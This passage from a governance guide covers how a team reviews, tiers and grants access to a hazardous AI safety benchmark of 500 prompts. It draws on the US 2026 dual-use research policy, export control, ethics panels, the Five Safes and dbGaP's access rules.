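Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that the policy takes effect in mid-November 2026, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives the same period for its implementation. The policy itself has no single effective date. It has a series of deadlines that run from its issue on 20 July:

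| Deadline | Date | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 18 October 2026 | The federal review body |
| 120 days | 17 November 2026 | Agency guidance for institutions, and the lists of entities of concern |
| 180 days | 16 January 2027 | Institutional review entities, contact persons and new funding terms |

"Mid-November" is therefore the deadline for agencies to issue implementation guidance. Even that date is not certain, because the policy's opening section gives them 180 days and a later section gives them 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts the 120 days from the policy's release, which would move the deadline to 25 November.

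Harvard Medical School's list includes notices up to 16 November, one day before the earlier date, so it cannot show whether NIH met the deadline. It still had the policy under future changes and showed no NIH guidance for it. Research that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stays paused until the agency sets its own requirements. A steward should ask the university's research office which rules it is applying and whether the new committee exists yet.

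### The dispute over the wording

The government argues that some experiments carry risks that no likely benefit can justify, and that the old rules made them hard to identify. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal office for health emergencies, presents the new policy as a "single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective ones, and stresses that vaccines and other medical countermeasures remain lawful. Cobb explains that the earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones are based on the possible consequences of the research. This is an advantage because an experiment with an unlisted agent can also be dangerous.

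Many scientists dispute that the standard is clear. ASM (2026), a society of microbiologists, calls the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous and warns that the policy will obstruct work on infectious disease. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, expects that the implementation could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). In November 2025, before the policy came out, EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, warned that the executive order's definition was hard to interpret and would lead to inconsistent decisions.

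The critics are right that the policy's wording is unclear. Research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome is ineligible for funding, while research that "could potentially" lead to the same outcome is eligible after review. The policy says an outcome has potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". Reviewers must therefore distinguish a substantial risk from a non-trivial one without a number or an example for either, and a mistake could cost an institution five years of funding. Agency guidance could fix this. David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz, two specialists in the field, have drafted a white paper on what the guidance should contain and asked other practitioners for examples, according to Pandora Report's *Syria's Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education* (2026).

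Vague wording and heavy penalties will probably lead universities to handle the same benchmark in different ways. One may decline to review the prompts because they involve no agent, while another may send them to its review entity to be safe. The steward might welcome the second response, since the entity has relevant experts, rules on conflicts of interest, and non-disclosure agreements for sensitive material.

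### Export control

Export control law restricts who may receive certain goods, software and technical information, regardless of who funds the research. In the US, the Commerce Department regulates most dual-use items and the State Department regulates military ones. The July 2026 policy leaves both sets of rules in force. Giving controlled information to a foreign person can count as an export even in a US office. The department responsible can grant a licence, with or without conditions, or refuse one.

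Most test questions are probably too general to qualify as controlled technology, which is specific information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item. A detailed answer key or a model's complete procedure might qualify, in chemistry and computer security as well as biology.

Under these rules, graded access may require a licence that open publication would not. The Commerce Department's regulations generally exclude information that anyone can obtain without restriction, as well as the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. A steward who withholds an answer key and sends it to six approved applicants may be unable to use either exclusion. If one of the six is a foreign national, the steward might need a licence for that transfer. Avoiding paperwork is not a good reason to publish a dangerous answer key, so the steward should consult an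 export lawyer before accepting applications. Li and colleagues took such advice before they released the WMDP questions.

Export officials, too, decide only whether a particular recipient may have the information. They have no reason to ask whether the benchmark is useful or whether its milder prompts combine into a plan.

### Funders, conferences and journals

A funder can review a release plan when a team applies for money and make its approval a condition of the grant, which gives it more power than most committees have. But some funders mainly encourage openness. NIH requires many grant recipients to plan how they will share data, and since October 2026 they have had to report their progress and notify the agency of changes to an approved plan. A team that promised to share a whole benchmark and later found 40 prompts too dangerous would have to report the change. It is easier to allow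 for restricted access in the original plan.

Conference and journal reviews start when the team submits a paper. At large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, technical reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who advise the organisers. The ethics reviewers can ask the team to discuss misuse or change the release, and the organisers can reject the paper. A prompt set is clearly within the ethics reviewers' remit. Journals have the same powers and can also arrange for someone else to hold sensitive material, as *Science* did for the Paraphrase Project, a study of AI-designed proteins and the screening of DNA orders.

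Few editors are obliged to do any of this. The July 2026 policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review for potential dangerous gain-of-function research. There is also no settled way to publish computational biology safely. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a workshop on the question that a *Science* editor co-chaired.

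The main weakness is that the review comes too late. By the time a paper reaches an ethics reviewer, the team has written the prompts, run the models and often posted a preprint. An editor who objects can refuse to publish the paper but cannot remove the prompts from the team's website.

### A broader trigger in Germany

Germany's system depends less on the type of research. In 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's main public research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, published recommendations on research with security risks. Universities and institutes then set up committees for ethics in security-relevant research. A project in any field falls within their remit if other people could directly misuse its knowledge, products or technologies to cause significant harm, so prompts about computer security can qualify as easily as prompts about biological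 viruses.

The German committees mainly give advice, and their remit is broad partly because they have little power to punish. The US policy has severe penalties, but its definition covers only biological agents. A benchmark steward would find a reviewer more easily under the German system, though a determined researcher could ignore the committee's opinion.

International guidance is even less binding. WHO's *Q&A on governing dual-use research* explains a global framework that promotes regular risk assessment and better education, but governments and institutions can adopt it as they choose.

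### Who has no mandatory reviewer

Suppose two US teams write the same 500 prompts. One is the university group, which has an NIH grant. The other is a non-profit funded by private donors, with no laboratory and no federal money.

| Reviewer | University group | Private non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board | Reviews any study with human participants, but not the prompts | Usually no legal duty to have one |
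| Biosafety committee | Reviews only laboratory work | None |
| US dual-use policy | University may have to check the biology prompts against the definitions | Government encourages equivalent oversight of covered research |
| Export control | Applies if controlled information reaches a foreign person | Same |
| Funder | NIH can set conditions | Donors can set conditions if they wish |
| Conference or journal | Reviews a submitted paper | Same |

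Posting all 500 prompts on its website without submitting a paper is the least careful way for the non-profit to release them, yet the release may never be reviewed by anyone with the power to stop it. Export control is the only compulsory check listed for the non-profit, and it generally does not cover published information.

According to the July 2026 policy, an interagency group will explore measures for privately funded research with gain-of-function potential. Such measures would close the gap for private laboratories, but they would help with benchmarks only if the government also stopped using a definition based on biological agents.

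### Voluntary review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review was designed for risks that institutional review boards leave out. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme write a statement about the harm their project could do to society and how they would reduce it. A panel of faculty from different disciplines responds, sometimes over several rounds. The researchers cannot receive the money until they complete the process.

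Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, who helped to create the programme, evaluated its first year with a large AI grant scheme in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). All the researchers who responded were willing to submit future projects, and 58% felt that the process had influenced their project's design. Dual use was among the issues that the panel raised most often. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 58% runs from 37% to 77%, and the figure relies on researchers' accounts of their own work. The results are evidence that researchers find the review tolerable and that it changes some plans, but the study did not measure whether it prevents harm.

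Under the Stanford model, a panel reviews a project at the proposal stage, when the team can still decide to write milder questions. But the most dangerous prompts may not exist yet. The panel is also unlikely to include a specialist in every field a benchmark covers.

An outside expert panel is better suited to the final decision because its members can read the actual items. For the 500 prompts, it would need at least one specialist each in biology, chemistry and computer security, someone who understands AI evaluation, and someone with experience of protecting sensitive information. No member should have helped create the benchmark or work for a developer whose models it tests. The federal requirement of at least five members without conflicts of interest is a reasonable minimum to copy.

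The steward chooses the panel and can ignore it. A steward can reduce this problem by giving up some control in advance. For example, the non-profit's board could resolve that nobody may release any part of the benchmark without the panel's approval, and publish that resolution with the members' names. A donor could make the same rule a condition of the grant. The panel would still have no legal authority over the public release, but ignoring it would break a public promise or a contract.

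A journal's conditions are a useful extra check, mainly because an editor has no stake in the benchmark, but they come too late to be the only one. A team with enough time should use a Stanford-style review at the design stage and an expert panel before release. If it can do only one, the expert panel is the better choice for a hazardous benchmark, since the release decision depends on details that a proposal does not contain.

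### What to give the panel

The steward's submission should let the panel disagree with the proposed labels, which a polished summary would make difficult. It should include:

- the purpose of the benchmark, who would use each part, and why milder questions would not serve the same purpose;
- the number of prompts at each label, the reviewers' written reasons, and the original labels for the 70 prompts on which they disagreed;
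- a release plan that covers prompts, rubrics, model outputs and scores separately;
- evidence of what is already public, including what freely downloadable models will answer;
- any separate plan to withhold harmless prompts because of contamination;
- the results of other reviews, such as a letter from the institutional review board or an export lawyer's advice;
- the financial and career interests of the people who propose the release.

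The panel also needs to read the prompts. Five people could read all 500 in a few days, so there is little reason to rely on a sample. They should read the 40 most restricted prompts in a supervised room or on a machine that does not allow copying, and only members with the relevant expertise need to see each one. The steward should avoid emailing these prompts or attaching them to an agenda. A public university should ask its lawyers whether the submission could be subject to an open-records request.

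The group holds 3,500 model responses to its open prompts, which is too many for the panel to read. The panel could instead check the group's screening by reading a random 300 of the responses that the group wants to publish. If the group cleared all 3,500 and 35 of them were dangerous, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one dangerous response. If only one were dangerous, the chance would be about 9%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the screening has no widespread fault, but the group still has to screen every response itself.

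### Recording the decision

The panel should decide separately whether to approve each type of material, approve it with conditions, return it for changes, or refuse it. Members may accept the prompts but object to the outputs, and a single vote on the whole benchmark would hide that difference.

The record should identify the exact version the panel saw. A cryptographic hash does this without revealing the contents. It is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The record should also give the date, the members present, anyone who withdrew because of a conflict of interest, the votes, the reasons, and any dissent. Each condition the panel sets needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it.

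For the university group, the record might show that the panel approved the 350 open prompts by four votes to one. The dissenting member thought a dozen chemistry prompts together revealed too much, and the majority answered that an undergraduate textbook covers the same material. The panel returned the outputs because the group had not finished screening them. It approved the total scores but refused a breakdown by theme for the 40 most restricted prompts. It also required a new review if the group adds prompts, changes a label to a more open one, or learns that someone has misused the material.

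The group then publishes a short version of its record with the members' names, the votes and the general reasons. It protects the full record, including the dissenting member's list of chemistry prompts, as strictly as the most restricted items, because a reader could learn from that list which published questions to combine.

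## Setting the levels of access and their conditions

An outside panel has checked the labels on the university group's 500 prompts. The group still has to decide what applicants at each access level must sign and promise, and how long their permission lasts. It should do this before it accepts applications, so that it does not write the rules with a particular applicant in mind.

### Open, registered and controlled access

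Archives of genomic and health data mostly use three levels:

- **Open access** lets anyone download the material. A licence can forbid training on it, but the steward does not know who has a copy and would struggle to discover a breach.
- **Registered access** is for users who confirm their identity and role and accept standard terms. Nobody judges their projects. The steward gains a list of people to contact if an item proves more dangerous than the reviewers thought.
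- **Controlled access** requires an application that describes the project. A committee decides each case, and successful applicants sign an agreement.

NIH (2025) distinguished controlled access from registration in a draft policy on human research data, whose comment period closed in March 2026. Under the draft, a controlled-access repository must at least review each request before granting it, authenticate the requester, restrict sharing with certain countries and apply a recognised security standard. A repository that only registers its users, for example through a form on its download page, does not qualify.

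A secure enclave is a setting where approved users work on data they cannot copy out. Stewards often treat it as a fourth and highest level of access, but they can combine it with any rule about who may enter. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes how the All of Us health programme does this. Researchers need a verified affiliation, ethics training and a signed agreement to enter the programme's controlled tier, and they then work in an environment that does not allow downloads. An enclave costs money to run and slows work down, so a benchmark steward should reserve it for items that very few people need to read.

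### The Five Safes as a checklist

Statisticians at the UK's Office for National Statistics developed the Five Safes in the early 2000s to decide how researchers could use confidential records. A data holder considers the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs separately, which makes it harder to overlook one. The table gives one possible condition under each heading for the group's 110 controlled prompts.

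| Heading | What the steward asks | Example of a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use? | The team will measure how often three named models refuse the prompts, and nothing else |
| Safe people | Can the steward trust these users to follow the rules? | Only two named evaluators, whose employer has signed the agreement, may open the file |
| Safe settings | Does the place of work prevent unauthorised use? | The file stays on one encrypted machine with no shared folders |
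| Safe data | Does the material contain more than the project needs? | A team that studies chemistry refusals receives only the chemistry prompts |
| Safe outputs | Could the published results reveal something hazardous? | Every published score covers at least 20 prompts, and the steward reads the draft first |

UKHSA, the UK's health security agency, applies similar tests to requests for its protected data. Applicants must show a specific and legitimate purpose, request only the data they need and work in a safe setting. The agency then sets the terms of access in a binding contract.

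A data holder can often relax one of the five conditions by tightening another. For example, a statistics office may admit a less experienced researcher if the records cannot leave its computers. This works less well with hazardous prompts because readers can remember them even if copying is blocked. The steward still has to be careful about who reads the worst items. Showing each person fewer items is more reliable because it limits what they could leak.

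### How dbGaP admits its users

The US Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) is an NIH archive that links people's genetic data with their health and other traits. It is a good model for a steward because its rules are public and detailed.

NIH's user agreement, in use since January 2025, requires an applicant to be a permanent employee at about the level of a tenure-track professor or senior scientist. Postdocs and students cannot apply, but they may work with the data under an approved investigator. The application includes a short description of the research. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, a signing official who can legally bind the institution reviews the request before it goes to a data access committee.

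NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) adds rules against impersonation and self-approval. Repositories must reject requests from personal email addresses, and nobody may fill two roles on one request, so an investigator cannot also sign for the institution. FaceBase, a research data repository, uses almost the same wording, which a benchmark steward could also copy.

The institution's signature gives NIH leverage, because NIH can respond to one researcher's violation by suspending the whole institution's access to every controlled dataset. A small non-profit with a single benchmark has much less to withhold, but it should still require the signature, because a contract with an employer is easier to enforce than a promise from an employee who may leave.

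Approved users may work only on the project they described. A new research question requires a new request, and collaborators at other institutions must submit their own. Approval lasts at most 12 months, after which the investigator renews it or closes the project. Users may not sell the data or pass it to anyone outside the approved request. They must report a breach within 24 hours and send a detailed written account within three business days. When the project ends, they must destroy their copies, though the institution may keep an encrypted copy of the minimum data needed to support published findings.

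NIH also posts each approved investigator's name, institution and project description online. This condition would be especially useful for a benchmark, because readers who know that a developer's staff had the prompts in March can be more suspicious of the developer's June score.

### The restrictions NIH added in 2025

NIH tightened these rules in several steps during 2025. In September, it also set common standards for its controlled-access repositories and phased them in until February 2026 (NIH, 2025).

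Users must now protect the data according to NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for sensitive information, or an equivalent. The new user agreement dates from 25 January, but according to WashU RIS's *NIH GDS Security Standards Update*, new and renewing users must attest to the standard from 2 April. Earlier users could follow the old standard until their project renewed or closed.

Some institutions were not ready. Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) announced in October that the institute, part of a large medical school, had to pause access to dbGaP and similar archives because it had not finished work on a standard with 110 controls. A small AI safety group would find such a standard harder to meet than a medical school would, and a condition that good applicants cannot meet excludes them. For a file of 110 prompts, a steward could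 supply a prepared laptop or host the material itself instead of asking every applicant to build a secure system.

**Countries.** Starting 4 April, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from multiple databases. The ban depends on where the institution is, not on the researcher's nationality. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reported that the rule left US collaborators of scientists in those countries unsure what they could share. A steward who copies such a ban should say whether it covers overseas branches, visiting staff and results. The steward can still test models from those countries. Marshall and colleagues, for example, ran BioTIER on several Chinese models themselves.

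NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) warns that entering controlled data into a public AI tool violates the ban on sharing the data. Approved users may train generative models on the data if NIH has approved that use. But NIH treats the resulting model as a derivative of the data, so users may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and must delete it when the project closes.

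A benchmark steward can adopt the rule on trained models, but not the rule on public AI tools, because evaluators must enter the prompts into a model to run the test. If the model runs on a company's servers, each test gives the company a copy of the prompts. The agreement should therefore name the services evaluators may use and require terms that bar the company from keeping the prompts or training on them. Evaluators can avoid this problem by running a downloadable model on their own machine.

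### Standard terms for permitted uses

When every archive writes its own conditions, researchers have to interpret each agreement separately. Judd describes a researcher in microbial diversity who must deal with ten or more databases, each with its own application process, and proposes a single agreement for US federal biological data.

Genomics already has a shared vocabulary for part of the problem. The Data Use Ontology, a standard of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, gives each common permission a code and a fixed definition. For example, GRU means general research use, HMB means health, medical or biomedical research, and DS means research on a named disease. Further codes add conditions, such as ethics approval, non-profit use or a time limit. On a draft NIH form for data submissions, institutions choose one of three standard limits, including GRU and HMB, or write their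 own if none fits.

The vocabulary is an ontology because it records how the terms relate. Cancer research is a kind of biomedical research, so a program can match a cancer project to an HMB dataset even though the words differ. The program can also flag a commercial project that requests non-profit data. The committee can then spend its time on cases that need judgement. The codes describe what a user may do, but they do not prevent a breach or show whether an applicant is honest.

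Hazardous benchmarks have no equivalent vocabulary in general use. Such a vocabulary would need at least the four terms below, each with a definition that settles the obvious disputes.

| Term | What it would mean | Dispute the definition should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation only | Users may run the items on named models and calculate scores | May a developer use the scores to choose between versions of a model? |
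| No training | Users keep items, paraphrases and model responses out of all training data | Does the ban cover training a model to refuse? |
| No redistribution | Users give the items to nobody outside the approved list | Which hosted AI services may receive the prompts? |
| No publication of items | Users may publish approved scores, but not prompts, rubrics or close paraphrases | May a paper include a redacted example? |

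A developer who tests 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score has partly fitted the model to the test, even without training on any of its items. An "evaluation only" condition should therefore forbid this use or limit the number of runs.

The ban on training should cover safety training too, because teaching a model to refuse the exact test prompts would inflate its score. Some safety researchers need hazardous prompts to train on, for instance to build a filter. The steward can give them a separate set that it never uses for scoring.

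### The terms of four benchmarks

Existing benchmarks differ widely in how much of their access policy is set in advance. The group has already borrowed from the sorting methods of two biology benchmarks, BioTIER and BioDisclose. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virology laboratories. Three of its creators later worked on BioTIER, and the two benchmarks have similar access rules. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models refuse many kinds of harmful request, from hate speech to weapons. Its creators distribute it through a gated page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

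| Benchmark | Kind of access | Terms specified | Left to the steward's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | On request | The applicant is an organisation with a record in the field | What counts as a sufficient record |
| SORRY-Bench | Registration before download | Users share contact details and accept a licence | Whether to block an individual user |
| BioTIER | On request | The request is reasonable and comes from an organisation with a track record in AI safety research | What counts as reasonable or as a track record, and any rules on training, redistribution and expiry |
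| BioDisclose | Redacted material open, the rest on application | Applicants state their purpose, intended use, affiliation and data handling plan. They agree not to redistribute the material, use it for "capability enhancement" or reproduce sensitive content in public | Whether to grant access at all, how much to share and for how long |

BioDisclose has the most complete terms, but they have a gap. "Capability enhancement" probably covers training a model to give better answers about dangerous biology, but probably not training it to refuse the benchmark's prompts. Zhu and colleagues also leave it unclear whether users must accept responsible-use terms to get the open files. Their ethics statement requires this of all users before they get the data, while their release plan describes some of the benchmark as unrestricted.

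BioTIER's data statement has no rule on training either, although SecureBio may set one in its agreements with users. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that developers with access could train on the benchmark. They kept a held-out set during development, which can help them detect such training later.

Stewards need some discretion because they cannot foresee every applicant. But granting access on "reasonable request" gives applicants little idea of what to send and leaves those who are refused with no stated standard to appeal to. It also allows a steward to turn away a critic and admit a friend with the same qualifications. The steward should publish fixed rules on training, redistribution, publication and expiry, and use its discretion only for judgements about particular people and projects.

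### Draft levels for the 500 prompts

The university group could divide its material as follows, subject to the outside panel's approval.

| Level | Material | Who may use it | Main conditions | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The 350 open prompts and their checked rubrics, redacted versions of the 110 controlled prompts, and total scores | Anyone | The licence forbids training, and each file has a canary string | No limit |
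| Registered | Screened model responses to the 350 open prompts | Anyone with a confirmed identity and role who accepts the terms | No training or redistribution, and deletion on request | One year, renewable |
| Controlled | The 110 controlled prompts, their rubrics and related model responses | Named staff of an approved organisation | Evaluation only, on named models, with no publication of items | Up to one year |
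| Enclave | The 40 most restricted prompts, their rubrics and related model responses | The few specialists who must read them | Supervised work, no copying, and a check of all results before they leave | Up to 30 days |

The registered level is a safeguard in case screening misses a dangerous model response, because the group can ask every registered user to delete it. The group could not do this if downloads were anonymous. Some users may ignore the request, so any response that already worries the reviewers belongs at a stricter level.

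Most people who want only a score on the 40 most restricted prompts don't need access to the enclave, because the group can test their model for them.

Any harmless prompts the group reserves as a held-out set need their own access rule. The group must keep them from developers in particular, and the controlled level would still let a developer apply to see them.

### Few levels or many

More levels let a steward match the conditions to the risk more closely. With only open and closed levels, the group would have to publish its 110 controlled prompts or restrict them as tightly as the worst 40. The proposal for pathogen data has five levels, partly because it covers everything from harmless sequences to enhanced viruses.

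Each extra level also adds a boundary for reviewers to disagree about, an agreement to maintain and another way to misplace an item. The group's reviewers disagreed about 70 of the 500 prompts with only three labels to choose from. Publishing a score for a very small level can also reveal individual responses. If the level contains two prompts, readers can work out almost exactly how a model responded to each.

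NIH had to choose levels of access for genomic summary results, which are statistics about a whole group of research participants, such as how common a genetic variant is among them. In its public consultation, it considered unrestricted, "rapid" and controlled access. The policy it adopted in 2018 left out rapid access and used unrestricted access for most studies and controlled access for sensitive ones.

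A steward should add a level only if it can name a real group of users who should have that material but not the next level up, and a condition that separates the two levels. Smaller differences can go into the terms of access. For example, two controlled prompts can share an application process even if one has a shorter time limit or cannot be used with hosted models. Three or four levels are probably enough for most benchmarks, and a set of 50 prompts may need only two.

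### Who should set the levels

The people who wrote the prompts understand them best, so they should propose the access levels. But their interests can lead them to choose badly, since they may favor open release to gain citations, or secrecy to hide mistakes or sell access. A developer that helped pay for the benchmark may prefer rules that keep its rivals or critics out.

NIH lets the institution that submits a study decide whether its summary results are sensitive, according to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy for the Management of Genomics Summary* (2018). In comments compiled by NIH (2022), one member of the public objected to this and asked for an independent, unaffiliated body to second each decision. That would slow down an archive that receives many studies, but it is more practical for a benchmark, which a panel can read in a few days.

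For the university group, the prompt writers would therefore propose the levels and the outside panel would approve them. A separate data access committee would apply the levels to individual requests. If the committee could also change the levels, it might relax one level's conditions to admit an attractive applicant, which would also admit everyone else who met the new conditions.

The steward should publish who paid for the benchmark and what influence its funders had. Several AI firms helped pay for the development of BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues state that no funder had a role in the risk taxonomy, which they developed with outside experts, including staff of the research organisation RAND.

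### Appeals against a level

A researcher who thinks an item is too tightly restricted should be able to appeal its access level, and so should an outsider who thinks a published item is too dangerous. This is different from an appeal by a refused applicant, who may accept the level and dispute only the committee's judgement of the project.

Someone who appeals against a restriction usually cannot read the item, so the steward can publish a redacted version and a general reason for the level, such as "collects scattered practical details". The person can then reply with evidence that the details have already been collected elsewhere. A panel member who did not approve the original level should compare that evidence with the full item and give a written answer by a fixed date, perhaps within 30 days. The answer may have to leave out the most important detail, so the steward should keep a full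 version of it for auditors.

### Lowering a level over time

Restrictions can remain long after the evidence stops supporting them. In 2008, researchers showed that someone who already had a person's DNA could use a study's summary genomic results to tell whether that person had taken part. NIH restricted access in response, and the restriction lasted about ten years (Becker's Hospital Review, *NIH reopens genomic database after investigating privacy concerns raised 10 years ago*). NIH reopened most of the results in November 2018 after long consultations (University of Miami, *NIH Updates Management of Genomic Summary Results Under GDS Policy*, 2018).

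NIH's *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018) explains that open access offered large benefits with low risk to privacy. NIH kept restrictions for studies that raised particular concerns, such as those of isolated populations or people with rare or stigmatising traits. The original caution was reasonable, but ten years is a long time to withhold data that proved mostly safe. Because the university group reviews its labels every year, it should consider much sooner whether a restriction is still needed.

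NIH now has a written procedure for "de-controlling" data, which means removing the need to review each request. Human genomic data is not eligible at present, but a benchmark steward can adapt the procedure. Under a version for benchmarks, a proposal to lower a level would include:

- the exact items and any protection that would remain;
- the reason for the original restriction and what has changed since;
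- an assessment of the risk, including what a reader could learn by combining the items with other public material;
- confirmation that the release would not break the law or any agreement with funders, prompt writers or other contributors.

At NIH, the repository makes the proposal, the science policy office reviews it and the chief information officer's office announces the decision, so a repository cannot approve its own request. For the university group, the prompt writers or an outside appellant would make the proposal and the panel would decide.

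The reviewers restricted prompt 207, a request for help with a failing laboratory technique, because the practical fixes were scattered across different sources. If a widely used textbook later collected those fixes, a biologist who had read the redacted prompt could tell the panel. The panel would confirm that the textbook covered everything in the full prompt, then read the prompt alongside the 350 open ones to check for dangerous combinations. Approving the release would leave 351 open, 109 controlled and 40 most restricted prompts.

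The group must also update the benchmark's version number to record the change. Developers can now train on prompt 207, so a later score on all 110 original controlled prompts is not fully comparable with an earlier one. The group could report scores on the remaining 109 prompts and recalculate the old results on the same set.

Raising a level should be much quicker than lowering one. If someone reports that a published prompt is dangerous, one designated member of the group should be able to withdraw it the same day, and the panel can confirm or reverse the decision within two weeks. If the report was wrong, users lose access to the prompt for two weeks at most. A mistaken release can be permanent, so lowering a level should always wait for the panel.

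## Deciding who gets access

Once the outside panel has approved the university group's access levels, the group can take applications for the 110 controlled prompts and the 40 most restricted ones. Its data access committee decides on these applications, while staff can admit registered users without the committee's approval.

### Why the authors should not decide alone

Papers often promise that data is "available upon reasonable request", which usually leaves the decision to the authors. *The five pillars of computational reproducibility* cites a systematic study in which requesters obtained the data only 6.8% of the time. Some authors may have changed jobs or lost the files, and an awkward email is easy to ignore. A committee can be slow too, but if it publishes a deadline, applicants can tell when a decision is late.

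The interests of a test set's authors can bias access decisions, for example when an applicant is building a rival test or suspects errors in the answer key. Shabani, Knoppers and Borry (2015) argue in *From the principles of genomic data sharing to the practices* that an independent committee is better placed to make fair and informed decisions. One of the test set's authors can still advise the committee, without a vote, on whether a smaller selection of prompts would answer the applicant's question. That author should leave the meeting if the applicant is a competitor, critic or collaborator.

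Some criteria that health data committees use would be a mistake for AI test sets. According to *Better governance, better access*, UK committees may consider whether a project could bring a long-standing study into disrepute or undermine the effort its investigators have put in. This caution makes sense for a health study, which may not recover if it loses its volunteers' trust. A benchmark committee with the same rule could turn away anyone who wanted to show that the rubrics were wrong.

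Membership could follow the model of a European project on rare-disease registries. *The EuRRECa Project as a Model for Data Access and Governance Policies* describes a core group joined by representatives of professional societies and patients, with other experts added depending on the topic of each application. The university group could appoint five permanent members: a chair from another institution, a biosecurity specialist, someone who runs AI evaluations, an information security officer, and a researcher from a small organisation who has had to apply for restricted data. It would call in a chemist or a computer-security specialist when needed. None of them should sit on the outside panel that will hear appeals against their decisions.

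Existing committees differ in size and voting rules. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 35 members of genomic committees around the world. The most common size was five to ten members. Majority voting and unanimity each accounted for 41% of cases, and the chair decided in another 15%. Requiring unanimity lets one member who spots a danger stop a release, but it also lets one member block a rival's access. The group could use majority votes for the controlled prompts and require the relevant specialist's agreement for the enclave.

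The committee should publish its members' names, its criteria and its deadlines. Shabani and colleagues looked at 212 committees listed in a European genomic archive and found that most entries gave only a contact person, so applicants to those committees could not see who would judge their requests or how.

### Matching the checks to the risk

In NTI's framework of January 2026, Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello suggest how thoroughly to check users of biological AI tools, drawing on six case studies and interviews with a further 15 people. They sort the tools into four risk levels, with stricter checks at higher levels. At every level except the lowest, the checks are one step lighter for users who work through the developer's server instead of downloading the model.

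| Risk of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the developer's server |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

A developer establishes that someone is an identifiable, legitimate user by checking their email address or phone number and their affiliation with a relevant institution or group. If the user also needs a reason for access, the developer confirms their identity more firmly, for example by video call or government identification, and looks for publications, conference participation or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. If access is for a specific project, the developer examines funding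 documents and evidence of institutional support, or contacts a colleague who knows the user's plans.

DNA synthesis companies check more closely when an order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, and often ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. A lighter check is reasonable for most benchmarks, because these companies ship physical material, while a test item, like a design tool, supplies only information.

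The university group could use the high-risk checks for both of its restricted levels, since it approves even the controlled prompts for a particular project on named models. But these checks cover misuse and not contamination, so the committee has to ask separately whether the applicant's organisation trains models and whether the people who train them could see the prompts.

### Following one application

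Suppose the director of a four-person non-profit in Nairobi applies for all 110 controlled prompts. She wants to test whether five downloadable models refuse dangerous requests less often in Swahili than in English.

A staff member first checks that the form is complete. This is worth doing within a couple of days, because 71% of the people Lawson and colleagues surveyed named missing information as a common cause of delay. Long forms probably make the problem worse. Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 committee members for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* and found that their application forms ran from 3 to 18 pages. The group's form needs perhaps four pages, with a fixed field for each thing the committee must know.

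The staff member next checks the director's identity. The director shows her passport on a video call, and the staff member contacts the non-profit using contact details found independently, since an impostor could put a false phone number on the form. To confirm the affiliation, the staff member looks up the organisation's registration and asks for examples of its work. The agreement also needs an institutional signature, which the chair of the board provides because the director cannot approve her own request.

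The committee then considers the project's purpose. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) reduces a genomic committee's work to checking whether the use and the requester are appropriate and whether the project has the approvals it needs. This project fits because the controlled level is meant for measuring refusals. Because the project involves translating the prompts into Swahili, the committee adds a condition that each translation be treated like the original.

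The redacted prompts would not work for the applicant's study, because a model may refuse a complete request and answer a vague one. The group can't run the models itself because it has nobody who can translate the prompts well. But she may not need all 110 prompts, since about 60 would probably be enough to detect a gap of 20 percentage points between the two languages. The committee offers her a random 60, which keeps the other 50 safe if the file leaks, and invites her to ask for more if the result is unclear.

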